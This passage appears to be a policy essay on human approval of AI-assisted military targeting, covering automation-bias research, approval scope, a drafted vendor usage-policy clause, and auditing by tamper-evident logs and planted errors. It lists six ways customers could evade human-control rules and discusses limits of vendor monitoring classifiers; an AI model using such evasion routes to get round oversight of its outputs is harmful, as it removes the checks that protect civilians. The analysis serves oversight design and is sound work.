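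The usage policy could include a standing exception limited by target type, place and duration. The target type should be munitions in flight towards the ship or base, since "defensive" is too vague a limit. This exception would fit the limits the ICRC wants in a treaty, because munitions are military by nature.

A limit on target type is not enough, because the system may misidentify a target. The Patriot system that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had classified it as a missile. The exception therefore also needs limits on place and duration. For example, it could apply only in airspace that the commander has checked for civilian and friendly aircraft, and only for a limited time, since an airliner may enter that airspace an hour later.

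The exception should apply only when there is too little time for a check. An attack drone that flies at 50 metres per second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away takes ten minutes to arrive. If officers can identify such a drone in one minute, they have time to decide.

The other option is for a commander to examine the situation and approve automatic fire in advance for one sector, one type of target and one period, perhaps a four-hour watch. The United States argued similarly in Geneva that people can exercise control through measures they take before using a weapon. Advance approval works for the ship's gun, but without strict limits a commander could, by the same argument, approve a minimum score for human targets in the morning and leave every later decision to software.

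The two options work best together. A standing exception alone would still cover a ship that had sailed into a busy port with airliners overhead, and nobody would have to reconsider the exception. With both, the contract would set the outer limits, and a commander would have to approve each period of automatic fire within them. An alarm would sound before each approval expired, early enough for the crew to respond. If nobody renewed the approval, the gun would return to manual mode, and the crew could still fire it themselves.

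If Patriot commanders in Iraq in 2003 had been required to renew the automatic mode every four hours, they would have had to consider each time how far friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles.

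## What must the approver know?

An officer with 15 minutes for each target can still check only what he has in front of him. When the software in the truck example proposes the truck at 10:00, the officer needs knowledge of three separate things:

- the system: how often its proposals are wrong in conditions like today's, and what makes it fail;
- the target: what the evidence is, how old it is, where it came from and what speaks against it;
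- the surroundings: who else is near the truck, and how much harm a strike would do to them.

Even a careful review can fail if there is a gap in any one of these. Officers who used Lavender needed to know that its mistakes often came from phones that had changed hands. An officer who checked the school in Minab against an outdated map would have needed to know the map's age. An army that bombs a house without finding out who is inside lacks knowledge of the surroundings, even if it has the right name on its list.

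### What must a user understand?

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, gives the most detailed answer. The user of an autonomous weapon must have "reasonable certainty" about its effects where it is used, so he must understand both the weapon and its environment well enough to predict those effects. He doesn't need to know the weapon's inner workings. But Boulanin and colleagues add that when a complex system fails, a user without deeper knowledge may not understand the problem in time to react, which engineers call "automation surprise".

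Campaigners ask for much the same. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls it "functional understanding", like that of a driver who knows that a car takes longer to stop on ice but could not repair the brakes. Minor and Moyes's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE ‘rolling text’ on autonomous weapons* (2025), written for Article 36, listed a clear duty on users to understand a system and its effects in context as one of two major elements missing from the UN draft. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 partly addressed this by including testing and training so that people would understand what a weapon can and cannot do. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the draft's rules on testing and predictability, though the group then cut predictability and explainability from the final text.

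The strictest view, in the ICRC's legal position paper, is that if a weapon's design prevents its user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, using it is "tantamount to blind firing" and therefore unlawful. But the paper expressly excludes decision-support systems, so it doesn't settle what the officer in the invented case must understand.

These accounts mostly concern weapons that find their own targets. Users of such weapons cannot know the specific target in advance, so the accounts focus on the system and the surroundings. An approver considering one particular truck can be expected to know much more about it. He must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts think statistical tools may inform that judgment but cannot replace it.

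### Which error rate?

An approver can easily misunderstand even the system itself, because a supplier can state its accuracy in several ways. Suppose drone video shows 20,000 vehicles, of which 200 are military, and the software classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It will propose 198 of the military vehicles and 1% of the 19,800 civilian ones, which is another 198. The supplier can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even though half of the proposals are wrong.

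The officer needs to know what share of proposals are wrong in the conditions he is working in. If 60 of the 240 proposals in the invented case came from night video and contained nine of the 12 mistakes, the error rate would be 15% at night and under 2% by day. An officer who knew only the 5% average would have no reason to be more careful at night.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

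The experiments suggest that language models' fluent explanations often persuade people more than they inform them, so making the software explain each proposal may not give the approver the knowledge they need.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The table shows how often each of the five groups accepted the answers. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

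| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

People accepted more answers, both correct and wrong, when they saw arguments for the answer or the model's full reasoning. A summary of the reasoning barely changed how many wrong answers they accepted. The group that saw arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, and it also accepted more correct ones than the group that saw the answer alone. It still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Each group had just 25 people, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

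Other studies also find that explanations do little to help people catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but made no real difference to how often they overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not improve decisions overall.

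The type of task seems to matter. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles. They solved 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. In a second experiment with visual puzzles, people who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes. People who saw probabilities for each possible answer corrected 37.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups had advice from different models.

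Explanations worked much better on logic questions from the US law-school admission test. People who read a language model's explanation recovered from 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer. This is probably because the whole problem is on the page, so a reader can find the step in the argument that fails. An officer can check a sentence such as "the vehicle has launch tubes" only by looking at the vehicle. An explanation might therefore help an officer assess an intercepted conversation, if he can read the original, but it is a poor substitute for seeing the picture of a truck.

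None of the participants in these studies was choosing military targets, and the AI was wrong in 40% or 50% of cases in the two experiments with the clearest results. An officer whose software is wrong 5% of the time has less reason to be suspicious, and so may well do worse.

### Are confidence scores better?

A score is short, but it may not help the approver make better decisions. Boulanin and colleagues relayed a recommendation from research on robots that screens could show the estimated accuracy of what they display. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice but still made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also cites a finding that people respond more to the accuracy they have seen than to a system's stated confidence.

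If the software in the invented case gave all 240 proposals a score of 95%, the scores would be accurate overall but would not help the officer find the 12 mistakes. Scores that vary with the risk of error can show him where to spend his time, but he still needs evidence to decide each case.

Showing an AI's uncertainty can also discourage people from looking for that evidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of small pieces of text made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors. A more structured display led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of where it might be wrong.

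### Does expertise protect the approver?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, the same kind of aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets did. The advice participants saw after their first answer was randomly right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

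If that is right, a short introductory course could make an officer more inclined to defer to the machine. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone, and it counted changes of answer whether the advice was right or wrong. The 16% figure is also less certain than the sample size suggests, because few participants were near the top of the index.

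Horowitz (2026) still expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The low rate at which West Point cadets switched to wrong advice is also encouraging. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), whose cases include the Patriot missile system, warns that people can favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. Expert approvers can be expected to review better, but they still need evidence they can examine.

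General warnings do little to help an approver. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested them on 500 people looking for health information. The warnings lowered trust in language models but did not make people more confident about when to rely on one. An officer told only that "the system can make mistakes" may become equally suspicious of all 240 proposals. He needs to know that it confuses pipe lorries with rocket launchers in poor light.

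Boulanin and colleagues draw on Hawley's work to describe more useful training. Operators should learn how the system interacts with its surroundings, what its limits are and how to handle rare cases. They should also learn from experience when it needs extra scrutiny. The training has to continue because skills decay without practice.

### Two officers and one truck

Suppose the truck is a civilian vehicle carrying pipes. The vision model has classified it as a mobile rocket launcher, and the language model has written: "Vehicle matches a mobile launcher. Visible tubes and the recent arrival at this site are consistent with preparation for launch."

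The first officer sees only this summary. The language model wrote it from the vision model's label, so although it looks like a second opinion, every statement in it depends on the mistake the officer is supposed to catch. However carefully he reads it, he won't learn anything that would let him reject it, so his approval is token.

The summary may also make him more confident. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites evidence that people notice the consistency of a language model's responses more than their correctness. A proposal and a summary from the same source will nearly always be consistent. Splitting up one system's output doesn't solve this either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw an AI's advice broken down by type of input overrode its mistakes less often than people who saw a single combined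 recommendation.

The second officer sees the drone video itself and a report from a scout who passed the site 20 minutes ago. In the video he may notice that the tubes are open at both ends and lie loose on the truck bed. The scout's report might also help him if the truck is a good decoy, or if the launcher has since left and a similar truck has parked in its place. The video won't help in those cases because it comes from the same camera the software used.

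The value of the second source depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. If it contradicts 90% of wrong proposals, it would catch about 11 of the 12 and miss one. But if six of the 12 mistakes come from an old map that both sources use, the second source would confirm those six and catch about five of the others, so it would miss about seven.

Two reports from different offices are not independent if both rely on the same database, and two AI models from different companies may not be independent if both were trained on the same labelled images.

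### What could the clause require?

A usage policy could set out the informational conditions as follows:

1. Before approving a target, the approver must examine the original recording or document behind the proposal, and at least one further source that the proposing system neither produced nor used. The screen must show the age and origin of both.
2. The screen must show the evidence against the proposal as prominently as the evidence for it, along with the civilians and protected buildings nearby and anything the customer could not check.
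3. The approver must record, in his own words, why the target is military and why the expected harm to civilians is acceptable.
4. Nobody may approve targets until they have passed a test on the system's known failures. They must pass it again whenever the system changes substantially.

The words "nor used" in the first rule are necessary because the proposing system did not produce the drone video. Without those words, the customer could count the video as the independent source.

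Each of these rules could become boilerplate. A customer could meet the source rule by attaching the same satellite map to every file, and officers might never open it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that links to evidence can reduce over-reliance on AI but that few people inspect the evidence. The rule is still worth having because sources can help people catch errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, while explanations increased their reliance on it. Access logs would show whether officers opened the second source and for how long, and a record of its origin would show whether it came from the same database. The best check is a training exercise with past cases in which only the second source reveals the mistake, since officers who approve those cases aren't using it.

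The space for contrary evidence could fill up with a stock phrase such as "no contrary indications", or with a warning general enough to fit any target. An auditor could search for identical sentences across files. For strikes that turned out to be mistakes, the auditor could also check whether contrary evidence existed at the time and whether it reached the screen. A language model may help write this part, since in the experiment by Palod and colleagues a model wrote the arguments on both sides. But it can only use the evidence it is given, so it can't mention the scout's report if that report was left out.

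An officer in a hurry will write "valid military target" or paste a sentence from the summary. If he asks a chatbot to vary the wording, a search for repeated text will find nothing. An auditor should therefore look for details that appear only in the original recording or the second source, such as the loose pipes. If an officer's reasons never include one, he probably took them from the summary. It also helps if he writes his reason before the summary appears, just as trainee teachers copied wrong advice less often when they had answered first.

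Training is a formality when it consists of annual slides and a quiz that everybody passes. The customer could instead test officers before and after the course, measuring how many planted mistakes they catch and how many correct proposals they reject. Both measures are needed because an officer could catch every mistake by rejecting every proposal.

### Does more information slow people down?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, persuasive explanations made people's response times longer and more variable without improving accuracy. A commander could reasonably object to a screen that adds six paragraphs to every proposal.

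This is a good argument against long explanations, but a weaker one against showing the original evidence. The clause doesn't require the software to argue for its proposal, and a customer could replace the summary with the video and the scout's report. The customer would then measure the time per check with the new screen, since watching a video takes an officer longer than reading two sentences.

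With the figures assumed above, however, the second source would wrongly contradict about 23 of the 228 genuine targets. Officers would have to investigate these further or let them go, and some might be launchers about to fire. Boulanin and colleagues treat both too little and too much trust in a system as dangers, because operators who have seen many false alarms may ignore a correct warning. A contradiction should therefore lead officers to look again, not to reject the target automatically.

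An army can also divide the work. Boulanin and colleagues cite research on military robots which found that one person cannot effectively watch the targets, the surroundings and the machine at the same time. The researchers proposed a rule for the number of people needed:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

By this rule, one drone with one payload needs three people. Each can concentrate on one kind of knowledge, but the approver must still know what the others have found. If the person watching the street sees a school bus stop beside the truck and the approver doesn't hear about it, the approval is uninformed even though the team has the necessary information.

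## What may a single approval cover?

An officer who watches the video and reads the scout's report may make a sound decision about one truck. If his approval also covers 39 trucks he hasn't looked at, reviewing the first doesn't make his decision about the others sound. A usage policy therefore has to limit how much force a person can authorise with one decision.

### From one truck to a whole mission

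The broader an approval is, the less the approver can judge about distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The narrowest approval covers one strike on one identified target. The officer giving it can see what the target is and who is nearby, and knows what the army would gain by destroying it now.

A group in one place, such as four rocket launchers parked in a field, allows nearly the same judgment, because one picture shows all four and one estimate covers the civilians around them. The judgment is weaker if the launchers are spread along ten kilometres of road, because there may be a village beside the last one and only fields beside the first.

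If the list has 20 launchers in 20 places, the officer can still check that each one is military by opening every file. Proportionality is harder to judge because the strikes happen at different times. Civilians may have arrived near the twelfth launcher by the time it is struck. The military advantage also changes because, as the ICRC points out, the value of destroying identical objects depends on the wider military situation. A launcher may matter less once the enemy has run out of rockets. US commanders do approve whole lists, which is reasonable if their staff have examined every target. In the invented case, nobody but the officer has looked at any of the targets.

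A broader approval might cover a category of target within an area and a period, such as any rocket launcher in one district until 18:00. The approver can judge that launchers are military targets and estimate how many civilians live in the district, but he never sees the individual targets and cannot know who will be standing beside a launcher that the software finds at 16:40.

The broadest approval covers a whole mission, such as "stop the enemy's artillery". The approver can judge whether the aim is lawful and worth pursuing, but the software decides almost everything else. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, stresses that armies must take every available precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. An approver cannot do that for targets nobody has found yet. The ICRC likewise holds that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their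 own as precautions, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues until the strike.

### Can several strikes be one attack?

Letting one approval cover a larger unit has respectable legal support. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that the military advantage should be assessed for an attack "as a whole", and the US law-of-war manual contains a similar position. A commander might therefore conclude that a mission is one attack and needs only one approval.

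The ICRC accepts part of this argument. In its example, an army sends loitering munitions against enemy radars as part of a larger air attack on the enemy's air defences. Destroying one radar may achieve little by itself, so the commander may consider what each strike contributes to the larger attack. But that attack must be a finite event with defined limits. Strikes without that connection need separate assessments, so a single assessment would not cover a series of unrelated trucks targeted during a shift.

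Even for connected strikes, only the military advantage can be assessed together. Someone still has to estimate the harm at each site separately, because one radar may be in a desert and another beside a clinic.

States also disagree about how to count attacks when a weapon can strike repeatedly after one activation. The ICRC considers each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object to be a separate attack, which begins when somebody activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must judge at activation every strike the weapon might make, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period in which it operates.

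### The ICRC's limits

A commander can judge every possible strike only if there are few of them. Suppose a weapon may attack three types of vehicle at any of 50 road junctions during any of six hours. That makes 900 combinations of target, place and hour, compared with five if the weapon is limited to one type of vehicle, five junctions and one hour.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a summary of its recommendations to governments, therefore proposes limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack".

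The limit on target type would allow only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These objects stay military, but others become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change quickly. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes it.

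The limits on duration and area make the surroundings less likely to change before a strike. A limit on the number of strikes restricts the damage one bad judgment can do. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs, provides a precedent. It exempts a weapon with sensor-guided submunitions only if the weapon carries fewer than ten of them and each is designed to engage a single object, among other conditions. The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

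The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 listed limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements as ways to ensure human control, and called for a "defined perimeter". It gave no figures for hours, kilometres or strikes, and neither does the ICRC. The draft also restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects". By July 2026 the draft no longer restricted the type of object, and the ICRC asked states to restore the restriction.

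### Weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Its main reason is that a person can become protected from attack within seconds, and the signs of this change depend on context. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look like one about to raise it and fire. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, but Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to talk.

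A person's intentions can matter too, and video may not reveal them. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps his protection, but if he does it to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in the fighting.

The ICRC adds that a swarm of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, which could violate the ban on denying quarter. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. It cites the 1997 landmine treaty as a precedent, since that treaty bans mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines.

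On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban. Stop Killer Robots had criticised the review conference's mandate for delaying such a ban, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The proposed ban would not affect an officer who approves strikes on individual people. But the reasons for it apply to him too, because when he approves a strike on a fighter at 10:00, he cannot know whether the fighter will already be wounded when the strike happens at 10:40. A usage policy could sensibly allow category approvals for missiles over open sea but never for people.

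### Artillery and mines

Commanders have long approved attacks on targets they never saw. An artillery commander may shell a wood because scouts reported an infantry company there, without seeing any of the soldiers, and an engineer who lays a minefield knows even less about who will enter it. Defenders of broad approvals can ask why software should have to meet a higher standard. Türkiye made a related point in Geneva in September 2026, when it said that nobody should read the agreed text "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript.

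The law doesn't require a commander to see every target. But an artillery commander chooses the place and time, and the shells usually land within a minute or two, so he can judge the wood he is firing on as it is now, including whether there is a farmhouse at its edge. His approval resembles one for a co-located group, not one for a weapon that may strike anywhere in a district during the next six hours.

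Mines are a closer comparison because the person who lays them doesn't know when they will go off or what will trigger them. States found the results unacceptable and restricted landmines in 1980. In 1996 they added requirements for fencing, monitoring and a limited active life. A year later, most states decided these rules were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them.

The 1996 rules also extended the ban on area bombardment to mines. Under that ban, an army may not treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. The law of war therefore already has a rule against combining targets for convenience, though it limits the attack itself and not how the attack is approved.

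Current military practice supports broad approvals less strongly than their defenders suggest, because commanders have given them within narrow limits. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

### The two-hundredth approval

If a policy rules out broad approvals, an army needs many narrow ones, and people get worse at giving them as the number grows. Some of the best data on this comes from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

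That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

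Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with that filter, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas an officer knows that people may die. Testers with long sessions may also have differed from the others. Still, the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and an error in a targeting file is often hard to spot.

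Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but 3% of its individual requests. People may examine one important decision more closely than a stream of small ones, though many users who rejected a plan may have preferred a different one. This is a reason to ask officers for fewer decisions, but not a good reason to ask them to approve a mission plan instead of its targets. A programmer can read the whole plan before approving it, while a commander cannot see targets that nobody has found yet.

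Frequent requests also lead people to create their own bulk approvals. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission requests. An army should expect officers who face hundreds of requests per shift to want the same option.

### How many mistakes get through?

The expected number of wrong strikes is:

wrong strikes = proposals × error rate × share of errors missed

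In the invented case, 5% of the 240 proposals are wrong, which makes 12 errors. If the officer catches a quarter of them, there will be nine wrong strikes (240 × 0.05 × 0.75). If he did no better than the programmers, who caught 13.6%, there would be about ten. He would have to catch 11 of the 12 errors to reduce the number to one.

Requiring more approvals may not reduce the number of errors that get through. If a second officer also caught a quarter of the errors, independently of the first, about seven would get through instead of nine. But suppose the two officers used to split the proposals, and now both have to check all 240. Each then has half as much time per proposal. If this cut each officer's catch rate to 13%, about nine errors would get through again. Each officer might also check less carefully, knowing that the other would check too.

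Splitting each decision into steps has a similar effect. If one officer had to approve the target, the weapon and the flight path separately, his 240 decisions would become 720. He would have 40 seconds for each. Fewer than 2% would contain one of the 12 errors, and people who see a long run of correct proposals come to expect the next one to be correct too.

The army could instead send only doubtful cases to the officer. The formula then becomes:

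wrong strikes = proposals × error rate × (share of errors not sent + share sent × share of those missed)

Suppose a filter picks out 48 doubtful proposals, which contain nine of the 12 errors. The officer now has ten minutes for each proposal instead of two. If he catches three-quarters of the nine errors, he misses about two. The three errors the filter missed also get through, so there are about five wrong strikes instead of nine.

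This result depends on the filter selecting the proposals that are likely to be wrong. If it picked 48 proposals at random, they would contain only two or three of the 12 errors, and about ten would get through, which is worse than having no filter. With these figures, the filter helps only if it sends at least a third of the errors to the officer. A filter that relies on the vision model's own confidence may not reach that level, because the model can label a lorry full of pipes a rocket launcher with full confidence.

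The army also can't rely on a quick human look to catch what the filter misses. In Anthropic's study, the filter let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of them, or about 5%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the filter's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the filter missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

The filter also leaves 192 proposals that nobody has judged. If the army strikes those targets, it is using an autonomous weapon for four-fifths of its strikes. A usage policy could let a filter decide which proposals get a longer check or a second officer, but not which ones need approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to working systems.

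### What could the clause say?

A usage policy could limit the scope of each approval as follows:

1. Each approval covers one identified target, or one group whose members the approver has identified and can see together in a current image. The customer must record it as a separate decision.
2. Nobody may approve a list, a category of targets, a minimum score or a mission in place of the individual targets. The software must not let anyone approve several proposals with one action, or copy an approval from one target to another.
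3. The approver may refuse or postpone any proposal. Refusing must take no more effort than approving, and the customer may not set approval quotas or punish anyone for refusing.
4. If the system changes the target, the approval ends. The customer may not use force against the new target until an approver has examined and approved it.

The standing exception for munitions in flight would still apply, within its limits on place and duration.

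The first rule is stricter than the UN group's "specific group of targets" because it requires the group to be visible in one image. An officer could approve a column of tanks on one stretch of road with a single decision, but three fighters in different parts of a city would each need a separate one. A customer might get around this by using a satellite image that shows a whole town, so the policy should also require that one assessment of the surrounding civilians can cover the entire group.

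Under the second rule, commanders could still approve lists to set priorities or assign aircraft, as long as an approver had also decided on each target. Bulk approval alone would breach the rule even if the officer had read all 240 files, because an auditor cannot distinguish his single click from that of an officer who read none. Separate decisions would at least leave 240 timestamps to examine.

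The third rule matters because a right to refuse does little good if refusing means extra work or trouble with superiors. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a two-page report, a tired officer will approve. He will also approve if his superiors count approvals, as the superiors of Israeli officers apparently did when they shouted at them to bring more targets. A commander may reasonably worry about an officer who refuses everything out of caution. The commander can test that officer on past cases with known answers and move him to other work if he keeps rejecting correct proposals, without holding any particular refusal against him.

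The fourth rule applies when a drone reaches the approved place and the truck has gone, but a similar truck is standing 300 metres away. Nobody has checked the second truck or looked at the houses beside it, though it may well be a launcher and the commander may not want to waste the drone. If the drone still has a working link, an officer can examine the second truck and decide; otherwise, the drone has to break off.

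These rules require many separate decisions, so they work only alongside the volume limit. Without it, the officer would have to give 240 individual approvals in one shift, and by the two-hundredth he would probably be catching fewer errors than at the start.

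## Can a complete clause be enforced, and does it withstand the known workarounds?

The rules on time, information and scope depend on one another, so a usage policy needs all of them in one clause. The draft below, about 200 words long, is an invented example that no company or army has adopted.

1. This clause applies to any system in which the model's output, including code, contributes to selecting a target for force, whatever the customer calls the system and whoever supplies the rest of it.
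2. The customer may use force against such a target only after a trained approver, free to refuse, has decided on it. One decision covers one identified target, or one group that a single current image and a single estimate of civilian harm can cover.
3. The approver must first examine the original evidence, any evidence against the proposal, and a source the system neither produced nor used, and must record reasons.
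4. No shift may decide more proposals than its approvers' tested checking times allow.
5. Approval expires at a set time after the last observation of the target, and at once if the target leaves the recorded area, new people appear nearby or the system changes. Silence is refusal.
6. Against munitions flying towards a ship or base, if there is no time for a check, a commander may authorise automatic fire in one cleared sector for up to four hours.
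7. The customer must keep tamper-evident records, accept agreed tests and audits, and bind its contractors. An approval it cannot document is void.
8. Meeting these conditions is not enough if the approval could not realistically have changed the outcome.

An annex would list the tested checking time, the expiry time and the longest permitted blind interval for each kind of target. The parties could then update a figure after a new test without renegotiating the clause.

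The word "contributes" is deliberately broad. It covers the translation tool in the Airwars story, and it would also cover a study of enemy factories that planners use months later to pick one to bomb. The study itself would remain unrestricted, because the clause only requires a proper decision before the bombing, and a planned strike leaves plenty of time for one. A narrower phrase such as "substantially contributes" would repeat the mistake of New York's hiring law.

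### The six workarounds

The table applies the draft to the six workarounds, using the 15-minute check assumed for the invented case.

| Workaround | Result under the draft | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Fails. A "database" falls under the clause if the model's output helps select targets. | The customer can say that officers read the output only as background. |
| Volume | Fails. The officer in the invented case breaches the clause with his thirty-third decision. | The customer can measure checking times on easy cases or list officers who were not on duty. |
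| Area or category approval | Fails, except against munitions in flight. | Staff can approve an area and fill in the individual decisions afterwards. |
| Old approval | Mostly fails, because the expiry time runs from the last observation. | Nobody can react during the blind interval, and the customer can describe a new model as the same system. |
| Silence as consent | Fails outside the missile exception. | An officer can answer every request without reading it. |
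| Splitting | Partly fails. One supplier with this clause brings the whole system under it. | Another supplier may provide the targeting model on looser terms, and the company may never learn where its own output goes. |

Most of the remaining gaps concern finding out what a customer did. Backdating decisions or padding the duty roster plainly breaks the clause, but the company has to discover that it happened.

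### What can the company see?

An AI company can monitor customers' requests when its model runs on its own cloud. The US District Court for the Northern District of California records that the safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. A company with this access could partly enforce the volume limit by itself. If a customer has registered one approver and requests 240 target summaries in a shift, the company can count the requests, but it cannot see whether the approver watched the drone video or whether a strike followed.

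Classified networks seem to differ in how much an AI vendor can monitor. Anthropic, which cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, told the appeals court that it has no "kill switch" either, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says that its classifiers let it "independently verify" that the department respects its red lines. If that is accurate, Anthropic's lack of visibility resulted from how the parties set up the deployment, not from secrecy alone. But OpenAI's classifiers monitor a model, so they may not be able to verify compliance with the draft clause, which mostly regulates people.

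An army that carries out strikes using a contractor's product may have no direct contract with the AI company. The Pentagon, for example, has used the government version of Claude through partner platforms since March 2025, and it was those partners that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Even if the product sends its requests to the AI company's cloud, one request may contain a translation and another a vehicle description, and none need mention a target.

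Asking the contractor can be risky too, as Anthropic found after one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. To ask such questions safely, a supplier needs a contract that says whom it may ask and how soon they must answer.

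A company cannot observe anything on a drone that has lost its radio link. The log may be destroyed with the aircraft, and investigators could read the software on the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia only because they recovered its computer. The company's main decision therefore comes earlier, when it chooses whether to hand over a model that can run on such a device. OpenAI says it does not hand over such models. A company that does should require the customer, by contract, to store the approval, the evidence and the drone's settings on the ground before launch.

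In all four deployments, the customer holds the most important evidence, namely what the officer saw, what he decided and what the weapon then did. Enforcement therefore depends on checks that the customer runs and that someone else can trust.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Each entry in a tamper-evident log has a hash, a short string of characters computed from that entry and the previous hash. If someone later changes the time of an approval, that entry's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The customer could still recompute the whole chain, so it would have to send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day. The auditor could then detect any change to earlier entries. The hash does not reveal the contents of the entries, but sending it out of a classified network would still need permission.

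Such a log proves that nobody changed the records afterwards, but not that they were true at the start. An officer can open the second source without reading it, and a commander can order a strike outside the system so that no entry exists. Auditors can find missing entries by comparing the log with the number of munitions the unit fired, but they need a different test to detect an officer who didn't read the source.

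### Refusal rates and planted errors

Suppose two armies each process 1,000 proposals, and in each army the officers refuse ten. In the first, the software made ten mistakes and the officers caught all of them. In the second, it made 50 and the officers caught ten, so 40 wrong strikes went ahead. The refusal rate is 1% in both. If officers refuse only proposals that are really wrong, the relation is:

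refusal rate = error rate × share of errors caught

One number cannot reveal two unknowns, and the customer will naturally credit a low refusal rate to good software.

An auditor can tell the two armies apart by planting proposals known to be wrong in the officers' queue and counting how many they refuse. Anthropic used this method when it swapped a dangerous command into its coding study. If 50 planted errors went into each queue, the first army's officers would catch nearly all of them and the second army's about ten, or 20%. The auditor can also estimate how often the software is wrong by dividing the refusal rate by the catch rate. For the second army, 1% divided by 20% gives the true error rate of 5%.

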